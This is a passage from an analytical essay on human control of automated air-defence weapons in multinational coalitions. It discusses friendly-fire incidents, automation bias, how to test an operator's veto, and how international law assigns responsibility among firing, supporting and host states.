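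The lawyer had no authority over the cruiser's missiles, and the officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. An order might have come too late for the jet that was hit, but it would have protected any others within range. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy partly blamed the cruiser's lack of training with the rest of the group. These people all served in the same navy, and officers from three countries who may have met the week before could hardly expect to do better without practice.

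Much less is known about the friendly fire over Kuwait during the war with Iran in 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters early on 2 March, local time, while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that in September, Congressional Research Service figures still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

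CENTCOM did not give a cause for the loss of the US F-15s and declined to comment while it investigated. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter shot them down. If they are right, a pilot was probably involved in each shot. It would be important to know whether the weapon was in automatic mode if a missile battery fired instead. Until investigators publish their findings, the incident is not sound evidence for or against automatic fire.

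### What accidents can and can't prove

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) looked for a pattern in air defence accidents. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems worldwide and examined four in detail. Besides Patriot, their cases cover the airliners shot down over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They conclude that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that states have quietly come to accept this as normal.

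They say an operator needs three things for meaningful control: an understanding of how the system chooses targets and where it goes wrong, enough knowledge of the situation, and the ability to question the machine's choice. The Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked all three. Nobody had properly trained them on the misclassification problem, their communications equipment was missing, and the Army had taught them to trust the computer.

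Bode and Watts chose the four systems because each had been involved in a failure. Studying failures is a sensible way to find out how human control breaks down, but it can't show how often that happens. It also can't show that automation makes accidents more common, which would require a comparison with engagements that went well and with crews who had less automation.

A human operator can introduce errors as well as catch them. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them. A person who trusted the system's data would have had more reason to hold fire.

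Experiments allow comparisons that aren't possible in accident studies. In one of the largest, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. How much people relied on advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how the adviser's competence was described.

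The middle group is the most worrying for a coalition, because a two-day course on a new targeting system could give officers enough knowledge to trust it but too little to question it. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and they were under no threat. Trained crews should be better at recognising aircraft, though the Patriot inquiries suggest that military training can also teach people to defer to the system. The experiment is better evidence that trust varies with knowledge than of how much a Dutch or Romanian crew would defer in combat.

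### A thousand proposals

An invented example shows the effect of a veto that works moderately well. Suppose B's software proposes 1,000 engagements, of which 10 are wrong. The operator catches half of the wrong ones and refuses 2% of the 990 valid ones. She stops 5 wrong engagements, lets 5 through and refuses about 20 valid ones.

The battery then fires at 975 objects instead of 1,000, and about 0.5% of its shots are wrong instead of 1%. But only one refusal in five is correct. Losing four valid shots to save one airliner is obviously worthwhile if the missed objects are small drones that another battery can shoot down later, but it may not be if they are ballistic missiles heading for a city.

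Pressure on operators changes how often a veto stops wrong engagements. The figures below are assumptions chosen to illustrate this effect. The last two rows use the earlier drone swarm example, in which the operators had time for only 40% of the drones.

| Situation | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Valid engagements lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions: catches 50%, wrongly refuses 2% | 5 | 5 | 20 |
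| Rushed and trusting: catches 10%, wrongly refuses 0.5% | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Warned about friendly aircraft: catches 80%, wrongly refuses 10% | 8 | 2 | 99 |
| Reviews only 40%; battery fires at the rest | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Reviews only 40%; battery holds fire at the rest | 8 | 2 | 602 |

The operator in the second row agrees with the machine more than 99% of the time. She blocks hardly any valid shots, but she also stops almost no wrong ones. A commander who judged her by how few targets got through might still rate her highly.

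The last two rows describe the same operator with the same skill, and differ only in what happens to the proposals she doesn't reach. If the battery fires unless she objects, most of the errors go through. If it waits for her approval, most of the errors are stopped, but it also fails to fire at about 600 real threats. This default matters more than the veto itself, and a state that negotiates for a veto without asking about the default leaves that decision to somebody else.

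Another problem, which the table doesn't capture, is that an operator may go for weeks without seeing an error if only one proposal in a hundred is wrong. Most Patriot crews in 2003 never fired, so they had little chance to learn from experience how often the software was wrong.

### How much of the decision is the human's?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes. Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain has none. To find the human's share, they ask how much uncertainty about the final action remains once the machine's part is known, and divide it by the total:

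human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is what the combined system finally does, and Y is everything the machine contributes. If the operator always follows the machine, Y predicts Z with no uncertainty. Her share is then zero, even though she pressed the button each time and the rules give her full authority to refuse.

We can put the figures from the example into a simplified version of the model in which Y is just the machine's recommendation. Suppose the software examines 2,000 objects and proposes to fire at 1,000 of them. The operator refuses 25 of the proposals and never fires without one. The total uncertainty about whether the battery will fire at a given object is almost exactly one bit. Once the recommendation is known, about 0.08 bits remain, so the operator's share is about 8%.

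This supports Douer and Meyer's main conclusion that a human's share can be low even when the system gives people major functions, which is why they call general policies of keeping a human in the loop "misleading". A's threshold would count as strong human control in most diplomatic texts, but under the model a typical approving officer would have only a minor influence.

A low share is not necessarily bad, though. A perfect operator, who stopped all 10 errors and refused nothing else, would have a share of only 4%, compared with 8% for the operator who made 25 refusals, 20 of them wrong. Someone who refused 25 proposals at random would also score 8%. The measure can therefore help identify an operator who approves proposals automatically, but it can't be used to distinguish a careful operator from a careless one, so it has to be read alongside the number of errors the operator catches.

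The model also relies on assumptions that would not hold in combat. Douer and Meyer assume that the characteristics of the human and the machine are fully known and do not change over time, and they leave out time pressure. A crew performs differently at the end of a ten-hour shift than at the start, and an enemy will try to make the software perform worse than it did in testing. The result is an average over many future decisions, so it would not settle how responsible the Patriot crew was for shooting down the Tornado. Douer and Meyer offer the model as one tool for comparing designs, which seems about right.

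### Testing a veto before anyone needs it

A state can test how well its veto works by planting errors in an exercise. The Defense Science Board recommended something similar after the Patriot accidents, when it asked for training with "unbriefed surprises". Organisers could draw on those accidents by simulating a friendly jet with a failed transponder descending towards a battery whose crew has lost its link to headquarters, then having a second battery also report the jet as a missile. They should not warn the crew that anything unusual is coming.

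Measuring how reliably an operator catches errors takes many errors. If she catches 5 of 10, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. But at a realistic rate of one error in a hundred, 100 errors would require 10,000 proposals, and if organisers plant errors more often, operators will start to look for them. Airports have the same problem with weapons in luggage, so they insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray screens during ordinary shifts and build up results over months. Air defence crews could do much of this in simulators.

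The organisers should also run the same simulated raid with the software alone. Otherwise they will learn how the crew and the software did together, but not what the crew added. The useful results for B are how many wrong engagements the crew prevented and how many valid ones it lost.

Organisers should measure refusal times at the launcher, because after A's officer says "no", the refusal still has to reach B's crew and the crew has to act on it. Averages can also mislead. The earlier cruise missile example left 22 seconds for the decision. A national officer who needs 15 seconds on average will sometimes be too late, and if the link adds an unplanned delay of ten seconds, even a typical refusal will arrive after the shot. Organisers should therefore slow the link, cut it without warning, and report the share of refusals that arrived in time.

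Disagreement between governments is probably the hardest part to rehearse. The exercise should include a moment when A's officer orders the crew to hold fire, B's commander orders it to engage, and C's controller radios that the target is a civilian aircraft. The crew's first reaction will show whether it knows whose order counts. If it spends 40 seconds asking, a faster computer won't solve the problem. The exercise could also include a test suggested by the Gettysburg investigation, in which the person who notices the mistake has no authority to stop it.

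Existing exercises could accommodate most of this. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe command-post exercises in which staffs face a live, free-thinking opponent in a simulation, and briefings in which subordinates repeat their orders back to the commander to reveal misunderstandings. Each red card holder could do the same for the veto by explaining what they would refuse, whom they would call and how the battery would receive the message. This explanation takes little effort, but it can't replace the test, since the crew that shot down the Tornado could presumably have recited its rules correctly.

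One successful exercise would not show that a veto will keep working. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, point out that people get better at predicting a machine as they work with it. Contingents in the Baltic states rotate, so a veto that worked in March may by August be held by people who have never used it. A new software version could also change how the machine behaves, so that the experience of those who stayed no longer helps them predict it.

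B may not want to share the results, because they would show its allies, and perhaps its enemies, how often its crews make mistakes. A and C could reasonably insist on seeing at least how many planted errors the crew caught and how many refusals arrived in time. A could make this a condition of supplying its radar data, and C could make it a condition of allowing the battery onto its territory.

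## Who is responsible when an ally's autonomous weapon goes further than a partner allows?

Tests and conditions make a wrong engagement less likely, but B's battery may still fire in a way that A or C had ruled out. Suppose the battery and A's radar crew are both stationed in C, and the battery runs in automatic mode under an allied commander from a fourth country, D. One night the battery shoots down an attack drone inside B's approved area. An hour later it shoots down a business jet, killing six people.

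A requires a human to approve every engagement, so both shots went further than A allows. But A's rule is a national policy, and only the shot at the jet is likely to have broken international law.

### Breaking a partner's policy

A state is responsible under international law only for conduct that counts as its own and breaches an obligation binding on it. This test comes from the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Courts treat many of the articles as customary law, which binds all states, although the articles are not a treaty.

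Shooting down an attacking drone breaches no such obligation. A's threshold binds only A's own forces, so B has done A no legal wrong, although A can protest or withdraw its radar. Boutin (2023) points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state that broke no rule is not responsible, even if it caused damage.

The answer would be different if A and B had written the threshold into a binding agreement. But allies often record such arrangements in memoranda of understanding, which many governments treat as political rather than legal commitments. Even the breach of a binding agreement would rarely reach a court. Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations*, expects states to handle breaches of intelligence-sharing agreements diplomatically and in confidence.

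C's limits have more legal force than A's because the battery is on C's territory. Under the Commission's articles, consent excuses an act only within the limits of that consent. If C agreed to automatic fire only at attackers and the battery fires at a stray aircraft, B may have violated C's sovereignty even if the shot misses.

### The state that fired

Whether shooting down the jet was unlawful depends partly on whether there was an armed conflict. In peacetime, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In an armed conflict, B's forces must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Many lawyers hold that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach this duty.

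In automatic mode, nobody at the battery had to form a belief about the jet before the battery fired. A court would probably have to examine the earlier decision to activate automatic mode and ask whether the officers who made it could reasonably have expected the battery to tell a jet from a missile in that airspace.

In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The court thought that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but it found no sign that they had taken steps to identify it accurately. It did not need to decide exactly who had fired, because it held Russia responsible for the actions of both its own soldiers and the separatists it supported.

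The shot is easy to attribute to B, because armed forces are an organ of the state and Article 4 of the Commission's articles treats an organ's conduct as the state's. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies this rule to autonomous systems and concludes that it makes no difference what carried out the individual action. The shot is attributable to B even if its crew disobeyed orders, since Article 7 also covers organs that exceed their authority.

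Boutin looks for the human conduct behind the shot. For air defence in automatic mode, she finds it mainly in the decisions to deploy the system and set its parameters, because an operator with seconds to abort has little influence. If an operator cannot assess the recommendations they approve, she would also look to the people who adopted the system. A's preferred mode would therefore not change which state is responsible for the shot, but it might change which officer's decision a court examined.

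### The commander who configured the network

Suppose D's general ordered the battery into automatic mode. Oktenli says responsibility could lie with the firing state, the state that supplied the data or the commander who set the network's threshold, and complains that nobody designates one of them in advance. But several states and an organisation can be legally responsible for the same event.

Article 6 can shift responsibility to a state that borrows another state's organ, but only if the organ is exercising the borrower's governmental authority under the borrower's exclusive direction and control. B's battery would rarely meet these conditions, because B keeps full command and can still forbid the crew to use automatic mode.

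The general acts for NATO, so a separate set of articles on international organisations applies. Under the International Law Commission's test, the conduct of an organ lent to an international organisation counts as the organisation's if the organisation has "effective control over that conduct". Formal command is not enough, so a court would need to know who controlled the decision to use automatic mode that night and whether B could have stopped it.

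The Dutch Supreme Court applied this test in 2013 to peacekeepers whom the Netherlands had lent to the United Nations at Srebrenica in 1995. The peacekeepers had made three Bosnian Muslim men leave the UN compound, and Bosnian Serb forces then killed the men. The court held the Netherlands responsible because the Dutch state had effective control over the peacekeepers' conduct. It also accepted that a state and an organisation can both be responsible for the same act. On that reasoning, B could not avoid responsibility just because NATO gave the order.

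NATO could not avoid responsibility by showing that the general had ignored one of B's caveats either, because the articles also cover agents who exceed their authority. But the International Law Commission (2011) cautioned that its rules on organisations do not necessarily have the same authority yet as those on states. Victims would also struggle to sue NATO in national courts, where it has immunity.

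The general's personal guilt is harder to establish than B's responsibility. Commanders can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a battery cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the general or another person committed one, and war crimes generally require more than carelessness. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), the time between authorisation and attack also lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. The general could still face discipline or a charge of negligence under D's military law.

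Officers who use an ally's software face a related problem. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike recommended by a partner's AI. The commander answers to Australian law and needs authority under Australian rules of engagement, whatever standard the partner built into the tool. But according to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard for such a decision. The article proposes that the legal officer ask whether the commander can verify the target independently of the AI.

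### The state that supplied the radar track

A did not fire, so its responsibility would most likely come from helping B. Article 16 of the Commission's 2001 articles covers a state that aids or assists another in a wrongful act, and the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that it reflects customary law. The helper is responsible for its help and not for the whole wrong. Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, sets out four conditions:

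- the state must give aid or assistance;
- the help must contribute significantly to the wrongful act;
- the state must have the required knowledge and, on Moynihan's reading, intent;
- the act must also be unlawful for the helper.

A's track clearly counts as help. The track contributed significantly if B could not have made the shot without it, but perhaps not if it only confirmed what B's own radar had shown. A and B are bound by many of the same rules protecting civilians, so A would probably defend itself by disputing claims about what it knew.

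Lawyers disagree about this condition because the article mentions only knowledge, while the Commission's commentary also requires the helper to intend to facilitate the wrongful conduct. Supporters of requiring intent fear that a test of knowledge alone would discourage states from cooperating. Opponents reply that requiring intent would leave the rule with little effect, because an ally can usually say that it wanted to defend a city, not kill civilians. Moynihan concludes that intent is probably necessary.

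*The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (Milanovic, Schmitt and Goodman, 2025) reduces the practical difference. It would accept an indirect form of intent, in which a state shares intelligence knowing that its partner plans unlawful strikes and that the intelligence will facilitate them.

| What A knew before the shot | Is the knowledge condition of Article 16 met? |
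|---|---|
| It was certain, or nearly certain, that B would use the track unlawfully | Yes; whether A also needs intent is disputed |
| It had credible evidence of unlawful use and deliberately avoided confirming it | Yes, in Moynihan's view, because this is wilful blindness |
| It should have known but did not | Probably not; the drafters did not adopt a Dutch proposal to include this |
| It knew only that any battery can make mistakes | No |

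An error rate fits awkwardly into these categories. If each of B's shots has an independent 1% chance of hitting the wrong object, the chance of at least one wrong shot is about 63% after 100 shots and 99% after 500. A could be almost certain that B will eventually hit the wrong object without knowing which shot will do so. According to Moynihan, most commentators require knowledge of the specific illegality, so the error rate alone would probably not be enough, especially as a mistake may be lawful. Recurrent errors that B refuses to correct would be much stronger evidence. Boutin gives repeated targeting mistakes as an example of how a supporting state may become aware of wrongdoing.

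What partners knew was much clearer in 2025, when American forces began attacking boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Milanovic and colleagues consider the strikes unlawful killings. They argue that after 20 strikes and 83 deaths, no state supplying intelligence about such boats could plausibly claim not to know how the United States might use it. But those strikes were deliberate and the United States had announced that more would follow, whereas B shot down the jet by mistake.

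A may also be directly responsible. If its crew carelessly labelled the jet "hostile", A may have breached its own duty to take precautions. If its radar guided the interceptor all the way, A may have done more than assist. Moynihan notes that a large enough contribution can make a state jointly responsible for the act.

### The host state

C let B use its territory, which can also count as assistance under Article 16. The Commission gives the example of Britain's decision to let American aircraft use its bases to attack Libya in 1986. Like A, C would have a defence if it did not know that B would act unlawfully.

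C is more exposed under human rights law because people on its territory are within its jurisdiction. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for what CIA agents did to Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whom Macedonian police had handed over to them at Skopje airport. The court noted that Macedonia had not asked the United States for any assurances about his treatment. Shooting down a jet is a very different case, but C would be unwise to allow an automatic battery onto its territory without asking how it treats civil aircraft.

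The families of the dead may not have to wait for governments to settle these arguments before claiming compensation. The NATO Status of Forces Agreement of 1951, which governs allied troops stationed in one another's countries, lets third parties claim against the host for damage that visiting forces cause there on duty. If B alone is responsible, it pays 75% of the award and C pays 25%. If A's crew in C shares responsibility and C has none, A and B pay 40% each and C pays 20%. These rules do not cover war damage. They also determine only who pays, so A could contribute without a court finding that it breached international law.

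### Must allies stop one another from breaking the law?

Under Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, states undertake to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. A state must therefore make sure its own forces comply. The ICRC also reads the article as requiring states not to assist violations by others and to do what they reasonably can to prevent them. The United States rejects that wider reading as a matter of law but says it promotes its partners' compliance as a matter of policy.

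On the ICRC's reading, A may have a duty to act even if it lacks the knowledge that Article 16 requires. Boutin describes the standard as constructive knowledge, meaning what a state should have known. If B's battery kept misidentifying civilian aircraft during a war, A would have to raise the matter with B and perhaps restrict its data. But the conventions mainly apply in armed conflict, so this duty would not normally apply when a battery shoots at a stray aircraft in peacetime.

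### Who reviewed the weapon?

B's lawyers should have checked whether the battery could be used lawfully before B fielded it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Thirty of NATO's 32 members are parties to the protocol. Türkiye has neither signed nor ratified it. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though its own policy requires legal reviews.

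Each state reviews a weapon against its own legal obligations, and Article 36 does not require it to share the result. A may therefore never learn whether B tested the battery against business jets. A's own lawyers may have reviewed nothing, because a radar is not a weapon by itself. Boutin argues that AI systems not usually classed as weapons can still fall under Article 36 as means or methods of warfare. If so, the allies should review the connected network as well as the launcher, because two lawful components may work badly together.

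Australia confirmed its Article 36 duty to review new weapons in a defence AI policy of March 2026. The Cove proposes a new review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model behind an AI system that supports military decisions. Scholars still debate whether the law already requires this for such systems. If an ally buys its software abroad, this rule would give its lawyers a reason to demand information from the supplier before accepting an update.

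### How the cluster munitions treaty handles allies outside it

If A joined a treaty on autonomous weapons and B did not, B might lawfully do something the treaty forbids A to do. Article 16 would not make A responsible for helping, because B would have committed no wrong. A's responsibility would depend on whether the treaty itself banned assistance.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has such a ban. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode at first and injure people later. Under Article 1, members promise never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer them, or to assist anyone who does. The ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* explains that some negotiators feared the ban would seriously restrict joint operations with countries outside the treaty.

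Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions was a compromise that lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might do things the treaty forbids. A member still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions itself, or expressly ask for their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. It must also urge its partners to join the treaty and discourage them from using the weapon.

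After Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, 23 of NATO's 32 members were still bound by it. In June 2025, a British minister told the House of Lords that British forces had operated with all allies, including in combat, whether or not those allies had joined the convention (Westminster Brief, *Cluster Munitions Convention*). Finabel (2023), which promotes cooperation between European armies, considers the clause necessary for NATO.

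Critics argue that the clause weakens the ban. The Monitor (2011), a research project that tracks compliance, argues that a duty to discourage use of a weapon makes little sense alongside permission to help someone use it. It also cites leaked American cables that show how hard the United States worked to influence this part of the treaty. The ICRC similarly wants states to read Article 21 as a whole, so that the permission to cooperate does not override the duty to discourage use.

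The wording has also divided members. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a few members opposed a declaration condemning all use of cluster munitions because they thought it incompatible with their right to operate with non-members. Members also disagree about whether they may let non-members store the weapons on their territory or carry them across it. Australia's law expressly allows visiting forces from non-member states to do both. New Zealand's law more narrowly protects its own personnel, who commit no offence "merely" by taking part in joint operations.

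It is hard to say how much the clause caused these problems. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has no such clause, but Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom made declarations protecting joint operations when they joined it. Leaving the clause out may therefore lead to several national exceptions instead of one common text.

### Could a treaty on autonomous weapons copy it?

A clause like Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions would make it easier for NATO members to join a treaty that the United States rejects. Belgium, for example, could support a ban without leaving shared air defence. But copying Article 21 unchanged would cause two problems that don't arise with cluster munitions.

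It is usually clear who used a cluster bomb, because one country's aircraft dropped it. But in a shared network, country A's radar might detect the target, country C's software might classify it, and country B's launcher might fire without anyone approving the shot. A clause that barred members only from using autonomous weapons "themselves" would leave A and C unsure whether they had used one. B's battery can also switch to firing without human approval within seconds, so an ally may not know that it has become an autonomous weapon.

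Whether a cooperation clause is justified also depends on which weapons the treaty bans. The European two-tier proposal would ban some weapons outright and regulate others. If the banned weapons were those that cannot comply with existing law, their use would already be unlawful for non-members, and the clause should not protect a member that knowingly helps with such attacks. The clause would be easier to defend for the regulated weapons, where B might lawfully accept less human involvement than A.

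A treaty could allow members to share general warnings, patrol together and serve in joint headquarters. It could forbid them to activate a prohibited weapon, write its target profiles, order its use or supply data they know will guide it. Campaigners could object that any exception makes a ban easier to evade, and some states would certainly test the boundary between a warning and fire-control data. But a treaty that banned all assistance without defining it might keep out the states whose networks matter most, or lead them to write their own exceptions.

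### What a cautious state can ask for

A can set conditions on its help without waiting for a treaty. Moynihan recommends that governments assess the risks before assisting, attach conditions, monitor how the partner uses the help, and withhold or withdraw it if serious concerns remain. The same steps could apply to radar data, bases or refuelling.

Italy agreed in 2016 to let armed American drones fly from a base in Sicily on the condition that it authorised each departure and that the mission was to protect personnel on the ground. Case-by-case approval works for flights planned in advance, but nobody could approve every radar track in a missile attack. A could instead restrict the type of use by labelling its tracks "not for automatic fire". Canada restricted its information by type of use in 2025, when it told the United States not to use it for the boat strikes but continued to work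 with the Coast Guard.

When a state sets conditions on its support, someone also has to check that its partners meet them. In 1994 American government lawyers advised on giving intelligence to foreign air forces that shot down civil aircraft suspected of carrying drugs. They said the United States should learn in detail how its partners used the information, and stop supplying it if a partner seriously broke the agreement. In April 2001, after a CIA surveillance crew pointed out a small aircraft carrying American missionaries, a Peruvian fighter shot it down, killing a woman and her baby daughter. The CIA crew had doubts about the target but failed to stop the attack, partly because of language difficulties. The agency's inspector general later found that required procedures had repeatedly been ignored in the programme's earlier shootdowns.

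A should therefore ask B for access to the logs, including the mode and software version in use, as well as a promise to follow the rules. An investigation clause could require B to preserve its records after any suspected wrong engagement, give A and C the relevant extracts within days, and let their investigators question the crew. The Dutch ministry found footage of the Hawija strike ten years later, which is a good reason to name the records and the people who must keep them. NATO already has a standard for safety investigations into accidents involving several members' aircraft or missiles, but these investigations are meant to prevent another accident, not to establish legal responsibility. Allies would need to agree separately on what evidence investigators could use in court.

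If A inspects the logs, it will find it harder to deny knowledge of any pattern of unlawful shots they contain. Article 16 does not impose a general duty to make enquiries, so a government might be tempted not to look. But credible reports from journalists or other allies could still reach it, and a court might then treat its failure to ask as wilful blindness.

If A does find a pattern in the logs, it can restrict its data to warnings, withdraw from the task or end all its support. Moynihan notes that stopping does not imply that the earlier help was unlawful, because the state may have learned something new. A should agree with B beforehand on how it would withdraw, so that B does not lose the radar during an attack.
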